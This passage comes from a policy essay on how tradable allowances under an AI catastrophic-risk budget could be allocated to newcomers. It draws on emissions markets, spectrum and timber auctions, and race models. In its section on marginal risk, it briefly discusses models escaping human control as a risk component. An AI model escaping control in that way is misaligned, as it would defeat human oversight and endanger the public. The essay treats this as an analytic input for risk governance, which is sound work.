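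Montero's small firms already have permits and are producing, but a newcomer to AI can't start without allowances, so hoarding can keep it out entirely as well as raise its costs. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery studied this kind of blocking with patents in 1982. According to Tauman, Weiss and Zhao's (2017) summary of that work, a monopolist will patent a technology just to keep others out if the patent costs less than the profit it would lose to a new competitor. It may then neither use nor license the patent.

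The same calculation applies to allowances. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year and a newcomer needs a block of units that has no other use. If the newcomer gets the units, the two firms will compete and earn 40 each. The monopolist would lose 60, so it will pay up to 60 to keep the units from the newcomer. The newcomer will pay at most 40, since that is all it can earn. The monopolist will therefore outbid the newcomer if a third party is selling the units, and decline the newcomer's offer if it already owns them.

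The monopolist outbids the newcomer because competition would reduce the two firms' combined profit from 100 to 80. Customers would receive at least part of the difference through lower prices, but they don't bid for allowances. A newcomer with a sufficiently different product could still buy allowances. If its entry cut the incumbent's profit from 100 to 50 and earned the newcomer 70, the newcomer could pay more than the 50 the incumbent would lose. In a market, a developer that opens up a new use for AI is therefore more likely to get allowances than one that offers an existing service at a lower price.

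*Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) limits Gilbert and Newbery's argument. It showed that when nobody knows who will make a discovery first, the incumbent may well lose the race. The incumbent has less reason to hurry because its new product would largely replace one it already sells. This is less reassuring about allowances, because buying them doesn't involve a race to discover anything. The monopolist would still outbid a newcomer whose business might fail, because that risk lowers both bids. If the newcomer has only a one-in-four chance of success, its highest bid falls from 40 to 10 and the monopolist's falls from 60 to 15.

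In the other reply, *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, Salant (1982) argued that if firms can resell patents, a more efficient newcomer always wins the race, but one firm still ends up controlling production because either firm may then buy the other's patent. Resale creates a similar problem for reserves. Suppose the authority gives a newcomer free units from a reserve. The newcomer can earn 40 by competing or sell the units to the monopolist for, say, 50. After paying, the monopolist keeps 50, which is more than the 40 it would earn against a competitor. Both firms prefer the sale, so the newcomer profits from the reserve by staying out of the market. A ban on selling reserved units would prevent this only if it also stopped incumbents from buying the companies that hold them.

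### Why five incumbents find blocking harder

When there are several incumbents, they share the loss from a newcomer's entry. Suppose five incumbents earn 10 each, and a sixth developer would bring everyone's profit down to 8. Together the incumbents would lose 10, which is more than the 8 the newcomer would earn, so as a group they would outbid it. But each incumbent would lose only 2, so none would pay more than 8 by itself to keep the newcomer out, and each would rather another incumbent paid. An incumbent with enough spare allowances would sell them for anything above 2, because the other four would bear the remaining 8 of the loss.

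Incumbents could keep a newcomer out by agreeing not to sell it allowances, but this would invite antitrust claims like those the leading AI companies already face. A single incumbent with most of the market could block the newcomer without an agreement. Suppose one firm earns 30 and the other four earn 5 each, and entry would take 10 from the large firm and nothing from the others. If the newcomer could offer only 8 for allowances, the large firm would outbid it, because preventing entry is worth 10 to that firm.

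Spreading spare units thinly among the incumbents can also block entry. Suppose a newcomer needs 10 units and each of five incumbents can spare only two. All five must then sell, so any of them can prevent entry by refusing, and each will want a payment of at least 2 to agree.

| Incumbents that must all sell | Least they will accept in total | Most the newcomer will pay | Can they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
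| 1 | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | No |

Blocking a newcomer therefore usually requires concentration or collusion, but a newcomer that must buy from every incumbent can fail without either. A small reserve could help such a newcomer a lot. If the reserve supplied six of the 10 units it needed, the newcomer would have to buy from only two firms instead of five.

Hoarding makes the public slightly safer, as an unclaimed reserve would. But an authority that wanted less risk could lower the cap without letting incumbents choose who competes with them. It could also confiscate unused units, but incumbents might then run risky projects just to keep their units, which is also a drawback of Europe's forfeiture rules.

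### What happened in real allowance markets

The best evidence for relying on purchases comes from the US sulphur dioxide programme, where most new power stations had to buy their allowances. Four companies received 43% of the allowances for 1995 to 1999, which could have given them considerable power over prices. Montero reviews two studies that found no sign that they used this power. Total emissions followed roughly the path expected in a competitive market, and the four companies became heavy buyers from 2000. By the end of that year, two of them had also each sold more than a million allowances, which a large buyer trying to hold down the price would have avoided. The studies are good evidence that the market worked, but not proof, because neither directly compared allowance prices with the companies' marginal costs.

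In the sulphur market, power companies mostly served particular regions, so one could usually sell allowances to a distant plant without helping a competitor. But AI companies sell to customers around the world, so almost any newcomer that needs a large allowance would compete with the firms selling it.

California's market for nitrogen oxide permits worked less well. Power companies received nearly a quarter of the permits, and one study in Montero's survey found that they used unusually high permit prices in 2000 and 2001 to justify charging more for electricity. They could do this without owning a large share of the permits because there were few trades and prices varied widely. A newcomer to a market like that would struggle to tell whether a price was fair.

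Wisconsin's Fox River may be the closest comparison for AI because it had few possible traders. In the early 1980s, the state let paper mills and wastewater plants along the river trade pollution rights. The potential savings seemed large, but Montero reports only one documented trade.

A treaty could make governments the sellers. The Kyoto Protocol gave about a fifth of the industrialised countries' carbon permits to Russia and a third to the United States. Montero notes that a country with that many permits could push up the world price by taxing its permit exports. A government might also refuse to sell risk allowances at any price to a latecomer that is a military rival.

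### Newcomers pay more to borrow

Even an incumbent with no wish to block anyone may outbid a newcomer, because it can borrow more cheaply. Suppose the authority sells a permanent right to one unit of risk per year, and the right earns its holder $1 million a year. An incumbent that borrows at 8% can pay up to $12.5 million for it:

$1 million ÷ 0.08 = $12.5 million

A start-up that borrows at 20% can pay only $5 million per unit, while the incumbent can pay $12.5 million, although the start-up would use the unit just as well. The market then favours the developer with the lowest borrowing costs, even if another would make better use of the risk.

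Selling allowances for one year at a time reduces this problem, because the start-up can pay each year's $1 million largely out of what the unit earns. But the start-up then has to buy again every year, and after spending two years and a large sum on a model, it could find that nobody will sell to it in the third. A company with xAI's resources could probably afford permanent allowances without expensive borrowing, so the cost of capital mainly excludes newcomers without wealthy backers.

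### Could developers trade risk at all?

The discussion so far assumes that developers can trade units of risk as easily as tonnes of carbon dioxide. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, but the risk from training an AI model depends on who trains it, how well they protect it from theft and what they let it do.

Suppose the total risk budget is 100 units and is fully allocated, with 10 units going to an incumbent to train a certain model. A newcomer with weaker security would impose 25 units of risk by training the same model. If the allowance is permission to train that model, selling it to the newcomer raises the total risk to 115 units. If the allowance is 10 units of risk, the total stays at 100, but the newcomer can't train the model until it improves its security or buys another 15 units. Measuring allowances in risk therefore keeps the total within the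 budget, provided the regulator assesses the buyer before the sale takes effect.

Economists faced a simpler version of this problem with pollutants that do more harm in some places than in others. Montgomery proposed two kinds of licence for them, one to add a certain amount of pollution at a particular place and one to emit a certain amount. Krupnick and Oates warned that trading the first kind would probably be expensive. The second is simpler to trade, but it leads to the cheapest result only if the initial allocation meets a very restrictive condition, which may be impossible to satisfy. So even on Montgomery's analysis, a regulator has to consider who receives the licences first when the harm depends on the polluter.

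Atkinson and Tietenberg (1982) explained why pollution licences tied to places are cumbersome. An authority that monitors air quality at 10 places needs 10 separate markets, and a factory whose smoke reaches several of those places has to buy licences in each market. An AI authority would have a similar problem if it set separate limits for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. A newcomer might find sellers for two types of allowance but be unable to start without the third. A single budget for all catastrophic risk avoids this problem, but the regulator then has to combine very different dangers into one figure for each developer.

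The regulator has to assess the buyer and also confirm that the seller has reduced its risk. If an incumbent sells 10 of its 20 units but carries on as before, total risk rises by whatever the newcomer adds. If the two assessments take six months, a one-year allowance will be half over before the newcomer can use it. The regulator could shorten the wait by assessing newcomers before they look for a seller, so that each already knows how many units its project needs.

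Errors in the assessments would also affect who buys. Suppose two developers each have a project worth $100 million that imposes 20 units of risk. The regulator correctly assesses the first at 20 units but accepts an estimate of 10 for the second. The first developer can pay up to $5 million per unit and the second up to $10 million, so the second will outbid the first. If the second buys 10 units from the first, the official total doesn't change, but the true total rises by 10, because the first developer gives up 10 units of real risk and the second adds 20. A market would tend to move allowances towards the developers that had most underestimated their risk. The regulator could limit the damage by using the same independent assessors for everyone and adding a safety margin wherever the evidence is weak.

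An authority might ban trading because of these problems, but a ban would create others. An incumbent that cut its risk from 20 units to 15 could not sell the spare five, so it would have less reason to improve its safeguards, and the units would go unused even if a newcomer needed them. The authority could instead buy back spare units at a published price and reissue them to newcomers it has assessed. This would keep some of the reward for safety and stop incumbents from choosing their competitors, although they could still refuse to sell. If the authority allowed neither trading nor buy-backs, a newcomer could enter only if the authority held units in reserve, raised the cap or cut existing shares.

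## Would auctions serve newcomers better than free allowances?

An authority that doesn't trust incumbents to sell allowances to their rivals could sell them itself. If it auctioned the whole risk budget every year, a newcomer could bid for any of the 100 units, not only the 10 in a reserve. But the newcomer would have to pay for them, and incumbents might outbid it. The first newcomer to apply would do better with a free reserve, but the reserve could run out before later developers arrive, so annual auctions would suit them better.

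### How a uniform-price auction works

Most carbon auctions use sealed bids and charge every winner the same price:

1. The authority announces how many allowances it will sell and when, and sets a reserve price below which it won't sell.
2. Bidders register and put up money or a bank guarantee.
3. Each bidder states in secret how many allowances it wants and the most it will pay for each.
4. The authority ranks the bids from highest to lowest and accepts them in order until it has sold everything.
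5. The lowest accepted bid becomes the price, and every winner pays it, even those that bid more.

Suppose an authority sells all 100 units of risk this way. Five incumbents want 20 each and a newcomer wants 10.

| Bidder | Units wanted | Bid per unit | Units won | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent A | 20 | $10 million | 20 | $100 million |
| Incumbent B | 20 | $9 million | 20 | $100 million |
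| Incumbent C | 20 | $8 million | 20 | $100 million |
| Newcomer | 10 | $7 million | 10 | $50 million |
| Incumbent D | 20 | $6 million | 20 | $100 million |
| Incumbent E | 20 | $5 million | 10 | $50 million |

The newcomer wins without any record of past activity and pays $5 million a unit, although it was willing to pay $7 million. Under grandfathering, incumbent E would have received 20 units free and the newcomer none. The other incumbents also lose, because each now pays $100 million for units it would have received free.

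Incumbent E gets half of what it wanted, which may be too little for its project, and a newcomer could have the same problem. The authority could let bidders refuse a partial award, but it would then sometimes have units left over. Large bidders may also ask for fewer units than they want, because doing so can lower the price of all the units they buy, and that saving can be worth more to them than the last few units. This reduces government revenue but leaves more units for small bidders.

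### The US reserve for new power producers

The US sulphur dioxide programme combined free allowances with a small auction. Congress gave nearly all the allowances to existing power stations and those under construction, and told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to hold back 2.8% for sale.

The reserve was mainly for independent power producers, which build power stations and sell the electricity wholesale. They had few old plants, so they could expect few free allowances. Joskow, Schmalensee and Bailey (1996), in *Auction Design and the Market for Sulfur Dioxide Emissions*, explain that these producers, along with utilities in fast-growing states, feared that established utilities would hoard allowances or that state regulators would discourage sales. Congress responded by adding a reserve, which the government's original bill lacked. Lenders probably mattered too, because the statute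 (reproduced by FindLaw) covered independent plants whose lenders had no claim on the owner's other assets, and such lenders would want to know that the plant could get allowances.

Most of the reserve went to an annual auction, which began in 1993. Anyone could bid, and the EPA couldn't set a minimum price. It passed the proceeds to the utilities whose allowances it had withheld, in proportion to what each had given up, so the incumbents were paid but couldn't choose the buyers.

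Winners paid their own bids instead of a single price. House staff had insisted on this because they wanted to maximise sellers' revenue. Schmalensee, then working on the policy for the administration, tried to persuade them that buyers would respond by bidding less, but they rejected his argument. In the first auction for current allowances, the average winning bid was 20.6% above the lowest winning bid. By 1996 the difference was only 3.2%, because everyone had learned from private trading what an allowance was worth. A single price protects a newcomer that doesn't yet know the market from overpaying by guessing too high.

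The EPA also offered 25,000 allowances a year at a fixed price of $1,500, adjusted for inflation. That was more than twice the highest forecasts of the market price, and independent producers had priority. A producer could get a written guarantee of these allowances before it built its plant. To qualify, it had to offer $750 per allowance to every owner of the plants covered in the programme's first phase and receive no acceptance within 180 days. It also had to keep trying to buy elsewhere. The guarantee protected producers against owners who refused to sell, but the price was too high for it to work as a subsidy.

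EPA's *Elimination of Direct Sale Program and IPP Written Guarantee Program* (1996) records that no producer had applied for a guarantee and that the agency had sold no allowances at the fixed price. Allowances were selling privately for about $80, partly because cheap low-sulphur coal from Wyoming had made it easier to cut emissions. The EPA ended the fixed-price sale and moved its allowances to the auction.

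The auction was most useful at the beginning. The first two private trades that companies announced, in 1992, were at $265 and $300. The 1993 auction cleared at $131, which correctly suggested that the forecasts behind those prices had been much too high. The first two auctions accounted for nearly half of all trading up to that point, but by March 1996 private trades had reached 6.7 million allowances, compared with fewer than 800,000 sold at auction. *The Market for Sulfur Dioxide Emissions* (Joskow, Schmalensee and Bailey, 1998), the published version of the study, concludes that the market was reasonably efficient by mid-1994.

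The independent producers' fear of hoarding was mistaken, at least in this market. The $1,500 offer did little to prevent hoarding, because it was nearly 20 times the market price and put hardly any pressure on sellers. A more likely explanation is that most utilities weren't competing with the plants that wanted their allowances, whereas AI companies would be.

The guarantee would therefore be more useful in AI than it was for sulphur. Suppose the authority keeps 10 units and will sell them at $15 million each to any newcomer that has offered all five incumbents $7.5 million a unit without any of them accepting. The newcomer would know the most it could have to pay, and incumbents could no longer keep it out by refusing to sell. The wait would have to be much shorter than 180 days if allowances last only a year. Setting the price would be harder. The sulphur forecasts were several times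 too high even though engineers understood the technology, and a price set too low would attract newcomers that could easily have bought elsewhere.

### Buying several years ahead

The sulphur auctions also made long investments easier under a system of annual allowances. Each year the EPA sells some allowances that power stations can use immediately and others that they can use only seven years later, so a company planning a power station can buy part of what it will need before it starts to build.

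Senate staff wanted the EPA to sell bundles covering many years, such as 100 allowances for every year from 1995 to 2015. House staff preferred to sell each year separately, hoping for a "feeding frenzy" among buyers who needed every year. The House won, but the frenzy never came because buyers could get the years they needed through private trades. An AI newcomer might have no such market, so a bundle would be more useful to it.

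Advance sales also let existing developers buy up future allowances before newcomers have been founded. If an authority sold every unit seven years ahead, a company founded this year would have to wait seven years or buy from an incumbent. That is close to grandfathering, except that incumbents would have paid for their units. Selling 30 of each year's 100 units two years ahead would be a reasonable compromise. A developer could secure units for the start of its project, and the other 70 would still be open to companies founded after the advance sale.

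### What happens when the price falls to a cent

The sulphur auction still takes place every March. EPA (2026) describes it as a public source of allowances for new utilities that receive none free. The spot price fell from $36.20 in 2010 (EPA, *2010 SO2 Allowance Auction*, 2010) to $0.56 in 2012. Evolution Markets' *Annual SO2 Allowance Auction Clears at Record Low* attributes the fall to the EPA's attempts to impose tighter, separate limits on the same pollution. In 2025 a single bidder bought all 250,000 allowances at one cent each, for a total of $2,500 (EPA, *2025 SO2 Allowance Auction*, 2025).

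If other rules or better safeguards made a risk budget easy to meet, other developers would have little need for allowances, so newcomers could get them without a reserve or an auction designed to help them. Newcomers would need help only while the limit was tight, which is also when incumbents would bid the most.

An auction open to anyone attracts buyers who never intend to pollute. Student environmental groups at law schools were among the highest bidders in 1995, paying $150 to $350 for allowances when the clearing price was $130. A campaign group that bought AI risk allowances and left them unused would make the world slightly safer, but it might also leave a newcomer without any. An authority could restrict bidding to developers, but an incumbent could still buy allowances and leave them unused to keep competitors out.

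Bidders must pay in advance or provide a bank's letter of credit, and the 2026 deadline for doing so was eight days before the auction. This requirement prevents frivolous bids, but the newcomer in the table above would have to put up $70 million to win units that cost it $50 million.

### Auctioning nearly everything

In the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a group of eastern US states limit carbon dioxide from power stations and auction almost all the allowances. Potomac Economics' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) found that 94% of the allowances in circulation had entered the market through auctions. The 66 auctions held by the end of 2024 sold 1.44 billion allowances for $8.6 billion, or about $6 each. In the second auction, held in 2008, 69 participants bid for 3.5 times the number of allowances on offer, and all the winners paid $3.38 per allowance, according to Energy Risk's *RGGI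 allowances reach $3.38 clearing price*.

A new power station in these states can bid four times a year on the same terms as an old one, but the price can rise sharply. Xpansiv's *RGGI Market Update July 2026* (2026) reports that the June auction cleared at $35, nearly six times the earlier average, and that allowances had been trading privately at about $45 just beforehand. A newcomer with little cash would find such a rise harder to survive than an established company would.

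RGGI can release extra allowances when the price gets too high, and it listed almost 7.9 million of them for its March 2026 auction. An AI authority that copied this would allow more catastrophic risk when allowances became expensive, so it would have to set aside allowances from within its risk budget instead.

Power companies in the EU have had to buy nearly all their emissions allowances since 2013. The exchange that runs most of the auctions publishes a calendar in advance, which lets companies plan their purchases, although the calendar can change. EU Reporter's *Revised 2026 EU ETS auction calendars published* describes one revision to include 50 million allowances whose proceeds go to a social fund.

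The government doesn't have to keep the money from an auction. In California, some companies receive free allowances, hand them over for sale, and get the auction price for each one sold, as the California Air Resources Board's *Summary Results Report* (2026) explains. An AI authority could give five incumbents 20 units each on the same condition. At the $5 million price in the first example, each would receive $100 million. Incumbents A to D would spend all of it buying back their 20 units, while E would buy back 10 and keep $50 million, the amount the newcomer pays for the other 10.

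Incumbents would resist this much less than an ordinary auction, and newcomers could still bid for every unit. But incumbents would keep the value of their free allowances, so newcomers would pay for what their rivals had in effect received for free. Incumbents would also have some reason to bid up the price, since they would share in the proceeds.

### Keeping some units for newcomers

A newcomer can lose an open auction even if it would make good use of the units. Suppose the authority is selling 10 units. Two newcomers want five each, and one bids $4 million per unit and the other $3 million. The incumbents bid $6 million per unit for all 10. The table compares an open sale with three ways of helping the newcomers, with amounts in millions of dollars.

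| Sale | Incumbents' units | Newcomers' units | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Closed to incumbents | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Five units kept for newcomers | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Newcomers pay 1/1.6 of their bids | 5 | 5 | 48.75 |

In an open sale, the incumbents buy everything for 60. If the authority excludes them, both newcomers win, the lower of their bids sets the price at 3 per unit, and the authority raises 30. Reserving only five units for newcomers reduces revenue much less. The newcomer that bid 4 buys those units for 20 and the incumbents buy the rest for 30, so the authority raises 50.

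In the last row, newcomers receive a bidding credit, a discount that lets them bid more than they pay. A newcomer that can afford 4 can bid up to 6.4, which beats the incumbents' 6. The price is 6, so the newcomer pays 6 ÷ 1.6, or 3.75, per unit. The other newcomer can bid only 4.8 and still loses.

If each bid reflects what the bidder could earn with the units, closing the sale to incumbents also loses value, because the newcomers would earn 35 from ten units that could have earned the incumbents 60. But incumbents may bid partly to keep rivals out. If half of their bid of 6 per unit was for that purpose, they would earn only 30 from using the units, less than the newcomers' 35. The open sale would still raise twice as much money, so revenue doesn't reliably show which sale puts the units to better use.

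The closed sale also lacks competition, because it offers ten units and the two newcomers want ten between them. Both could bid close to zero and win, much as the lone bidder did in the 2025 sulphur auction. To prevent this, the authority needs to set a minimum price or offer fewer units than the newcomers want.

### What became of Canada's new phone companies

Governments have often reserved lots for new entrants when selling licences to use radio frequencies, known as spectrum. A mobile phone company can't operate without spectrum, much as an AI developer couldn't operate without units under a risk budget. In 2008 Canada auctioned 105 megahertz, reserving 40 for new entrants. The goals were lower prices, better service and more choice (Government of Canada, 2007). Fifteen companies bid a total of almost C$4.3 billion (Government of Canada, 2008).

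Besides offering spectrum, the government required established phone companies to carry calls for a new company's customers, because a new company has no masts outside the first places it serves. Mondaq's *Canada Launches AWS Auction* describes the obligation as lasting at least ten years outside a company's licensed area and five years inside it, with a possible extension. An AI newcomer that had to rent computing power from a rival might need similar help, because it couldn't use an allowance without hardware.

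Canada also limited resale. Industry Canada's *Framework for Spectrum Auctions in Canada* (1998) normally allowed companies to transfer their licences. But for five years, a new entrant could transfer a licence for reserved spectrum only to a company that would also have qualified as a new entrant, according to Mondaq's *Licensing Framework for Auction of AWS Spectrum and the CRTC's Canwest Decision*.

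The Wire Report's *Auction Day 39* (2008) lists some of the winners, including Globalive, which launched Wind Mobile; Data & Audio-Visual Enterprises, which launched Mobilicity; and Shaw, a cable company. Shaw gave up its plan for a conventional mobile network in 2011. Mobilicity ran short of money, and in 2013 the government blocked its sale to Telus, one of the three national incumbents, because the five-year restriction hadn't expired. Mobilicity then sought protection from its creditors. In 2015, after the restriction ended, Rogers, another national incumbent, acquired Mobilicity and Shaw's unused licences, but had to pass some of the spectrum on to Wind.

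Wind did better. Shaw bought it in 2016 and renamed it Freedom Mobile. When Rogers took over Shaw in 2023, regulators allowed the deal only after Shaw had sold Freedom to Videotron, a Quebec cable company that had also bought reserved spectrum in 2008. The auction eventually helped create a fourth large competitor, but this took 15 years. The entrant that lasted already had an established business in another industry, and larger companies absorbed the start-ups.

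The resale limit held for its full legal term. It stopped Telus from buying Mobilicity, but Mobilicity still didn't attract enough customers to survive, and after the limit ended an incumbent got much of the spectrum. If risk allowances expired every year, an incumbent would have less to gain from buying a failed newcomer, because it could use the newcomer's allowances only for the rest of that year.

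Canada kept trying to help new entrants. *Canada looks to bolster new entrants (again) with AWS-3 auction* (Meyer, 2014) reported that the government would set aside 30 of the next 50 megahertz for them because the national incumbents still dominated the market. The government set aside spectrum again in 2021. For a later sale, it instead placed a five-year limit on how much spectrum any company could hold in two related bands, according to ISED, the department that now manages Canada's spectrum.

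A limit on holdings could work well for AI because the authority wouldn't have to decide who counts as a newcomer. If no developer could buy more than 18 of the 100 units, five incumbents could take at most 90, leaving at least 10 for others. RGGI has a similar but looser rule, which stops any bidder from buying more than a quarter of the allowances in an auction. The AI limit would need to fall as the industry grew, since six developers couldn't each buy 18 units from a budget of 100.

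### Discounts instead of reserved units

The best evidence on whether to reserve lots or give discounts comes from timber auctions. Athey, Coey and Levin (2013), in *Set-Asides and Subsidies in Auctions*, studied 1,330 US Forest Service sales in California, 163 of them reserved for small businesses. They modeled how firms decide whether to enter a sale and how much to bid, and estimated the model using only the sales open to all firms. The model predicted the average price and number of bidders in the reserved sales to within 5%, which is a good reason to take its other predictions seriously.

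Closing a timber sale to large firms cut its economic value by about 17%, because the timber often went to a firm that could get less value from it. Revenue fell by only about 5%, because more small firms bid when they knew they wouldn't face the large ones, an average of 4.7 per sale instead of 2.6. Without those extra bidders, revenue would have fallen by 30%.

A discount for small firms did better. If small firms in every sale paid their bid divided by 1.06, they would win as much timber as they did under the existing policy, prices would be 4% higher, and large firms' profits would fall by less than 2%. A discount can raise revenue because a strong bidder has to bid more to win. Athey and colleagues illustrate this with one large firm, which values a tract at anything from 0 to 30, and two small firms, which value it at anything from 0 to 10. If learning the value costs 0.75, the small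 firms don't enter, and the large firm wins and pays nothing. If a small firm can win with a bid one-third as high as the large firm's, all three enter and the expected price is 8⅓.

A 6% discount would achieve nothing in the example with ten units of risk, where the stronger newcomer needed its bids to be counted as more than 50% higher. Small timber firms were close competitors and would have won 53% of sales without help, whereas AI newcomers may be much further behind. There were also more than a thousand timber sales, so bad luck in some would balance good luck in others. Athey and colleagues accept that the guarantee a reserved lot provides may matter more in a one-off sale, such as one for radio spectrum. An annual auction of risk units falls between the two, but a start-up that loses even once may not survive until the next.

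The paper also found that reserved sales could have done almost as well as discounts if the Forest Service had reserved the tracts where large firms had the least advantage. If an AI authority could identify the kinds of work in which newcomers are nearly as productive as incumbents, it might similarly reserve units for that work.

Discounts attract people who only pretend to qualify. The United States gives bidding credits in its spectrum auctions to "designated entities", which are mostly small businesses and rural phone companies. In an auction that ended in 2015, two small companies, Northstar and SNR, won licences for $13.3 billion and claimed credits worth $3.3 billion. The satellite television company Dish owned 85% of each. The Federal Communications Commission decided that Dish controlled them and refused the discount. In 2006, the investor Mario Gabelli and others paid about $130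 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle claims that they had used sham small businesses to win licences at a discount.

Generous payment terms caused a different problem. In 1996 the start-up NextWave bid $4.7 billion for licences that the government had reserved for smaller companies, which could pay in instalments. NextWave went bankrupt two years later, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that the government couldn't simply take the licences back. The spectrum sat largely unused in the meantime. An AI authority could avoid most of these problems by selling units for one year at a time and requiring payment before work starts, though that would again favour newcomers with rich backers.

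### Would the risk go to the richest developer?

An auction gives units to whoever will pay the most for them, and the highest bidder may not be the safest. Suppose a rich developer has a project worth $400 million that would use 20 units, so it can pay up to $20 million per unit. A more careful newcomer has a project worth $60 million that would use only five units, so it can pay up to $12 million per unit. The rich developer would outbid the newcomer even though its project is four times as risky.

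If the newcomer could do the $400 million project with five units, it could pay $80 million for each and would win easily. An auction therefore favors safer developers when they compete to do similar work. It won't help a safe developer whose work earns much less money, even if that work is very useful to the public. Still, if the official estimates are right, total risk stays within the budget whoever wins.

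If the regulator's risk estimates are wrong, an auction, like private trading, favours developers whose risk has been underestimated. The authority could reduce this danger by assessing each project's safeguards before the auction, rejecting projects that fell below a minimum standard, and fixing the number of units each remaining project would need. Their developers would then bid against each other on price.

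Screening only excludes bidders that fall below a minimum safety standard, so money still matters among those that pass. The authority could also give safer bidders a credit. In the example, the careful newcomer would beat the rich developer if its bids counted for 70% more. But a credit that large would make a favourable safety assessment worth a lot of money, so developers would work hard to get one.

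The screen could itself keep newcomers out. Incumbents already have years of test results, so requiring a long safety record would favor them much as grandfathering does. The authority should instead judge developers on the safeguards they will have in place when their projects start, and it could use auction proceeds to pay for small developers' first assessments.

Bidders should also be screened before the sale. In 2008, Canada gave winning bidders ten business days after the auction to prove that they met its ownership rules, and any that failed would lose their licences and pay a penalty. That works for a question lawyers can settle from company records, but a safety assessment could take up much of the term of a one-year allowance.

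## Does a newcomer add as much risk as its allowances say?

A newcomer that buys 10 units at auction, or receives them from a reserve, takes up a tenth of the 100-unit budget on paper, but its arrival may change the world's total risk by more or less than that. It might add very little risk if its model does nothing that existing models can't already do, or a lot if it makes its rivals nervous enough to take less care over safety. Where these effects are large and predictable, the authority should require newcomers to hold more or fewer units than their own projects seem to need.

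### When rivals already offer the same capability

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with some baseline, such as a world without that model. Suppose a newcomer's model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, but five rivals already sell models that would help just as much. The terrorist gains little from a sixth, so the newcomer's marginal risk may be close to zero.

Some AI companies already reason this way about their own models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks made some comparison with what rivals or the public already had. The table gives the relevant clauses as of October 2025.

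| Company | How the comparison works |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | May lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones, and would then press the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind | May protect a model less strictly if public models are about as capable and less secure |
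| Meta | Counts a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without it |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, to announce the change, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. By August the company was rewriting it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

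Anthropic's February 2026 policy promises to delay dangerous work "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the February rewrite points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

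If companies can relax safeguards because a rival's model is already available, a newcomer could argue on the same grounds that it should need fewer allowances. But the argument holds only for misuse, and only under conditions that Williams and colleagues find doubtful. Criminals would have to know about the rival's model and be able to switch to it easily. They would also have to gain nothing from combining the two models, although models with different strengths can do more harm together.

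The argument is weaker still for other dangers. Accidents become more likely as more people use unsafe models. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second one like it could roughly double the chance of an escape. So if 4 of a newcomer's 10 units came from misuse and 6 from loss of control, it would still add 6 units even if its misuse risk completely duplicated its rivals'.

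Marginal risks also don't add up to the total. Suppose six models together create a misuse risk of 4 units, and any one of them alone would create the same 4. Removing a single model changes nothing, so each developer can truthfully claim a marginal risk of zero, and the authority would record no risk. If the authority instead assigned risk in order of arrival, the first developer would need allowances for all 4 units and the latecomers would need none. Splitting the 4 units equally would give the right total, at two-thirds of a unit each, but everyone's share would change whenever a developer entered or left.

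Courts face a similar problem with asbestos. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spent time at five mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's owner can say that he would have fallen ill without that mine, yet courts in some countries would hold all five owners liable. The researchers also doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it relax safety because a competitor had killed more people. European transport regulation does compare new systems with existing ones, but it requires the new ones to be no more dangerous.

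Measuring marginal risk is still useful for deciding whether a particular safeguard is worth adopting, but a shared budget has to be based on overall risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's new risk reports cover both.

### When two developers can fail for the same reason

Adding up allowances gives an accurate total only if the developers' disasters are independent. But developers use similar training methods and often rent hardware from the same companies. Followers that train on a leader's outputs might also copy its flaws.

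Take two developers with 10 units each, and suppose that 5 of those units come from a flaw that would make both fail together. The total is then:

5 (shared) + 5 (first developer alone) + 5 (second developer alone) = 15 units

If two developers each impose 10 units of risk, and 5 of those units come from a common cause, their allowances add up to 20 but the total risk is 15, because the shared 5 units count only once. If n developers each impose r units, of which c come from the common cause, the total is c + n(r − c). Six developers like these would impose 35 units instead of 60, and the sixth would add only 5.

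Part of this saving arises because the budget measures risk by counting years with at least one disaster, not total disasters. Over a million years, the two developers would cause an average of 20 disasters, but in only 15 different years, because both would fail in 5 of those years. If two disasters in the same year do twice as much harm as one, the expected harm hasn't fallen.

A discount for shared causes would also reward copying. A newcomer that used the incumbents' methods would need allowances for only 5 of its 10 units of risk, while one that imposed the same risk with an original method would need allowances for all 10. That would encourage the whole industry to share one flaw. The discount would also require the regulator to know which flaws developers share before any of those flaws has caused a disaster. Counting each developer's full risk overstates the total, but that is safer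 than understating it.

### How competition can raise everyone's risk

A newcomer could also add more than its own risk if its rivals respond by taking less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this as a race to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each of n teams draws a capability at random between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than taking risks.
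2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
3. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The enmity e runs from 0, when teams don't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

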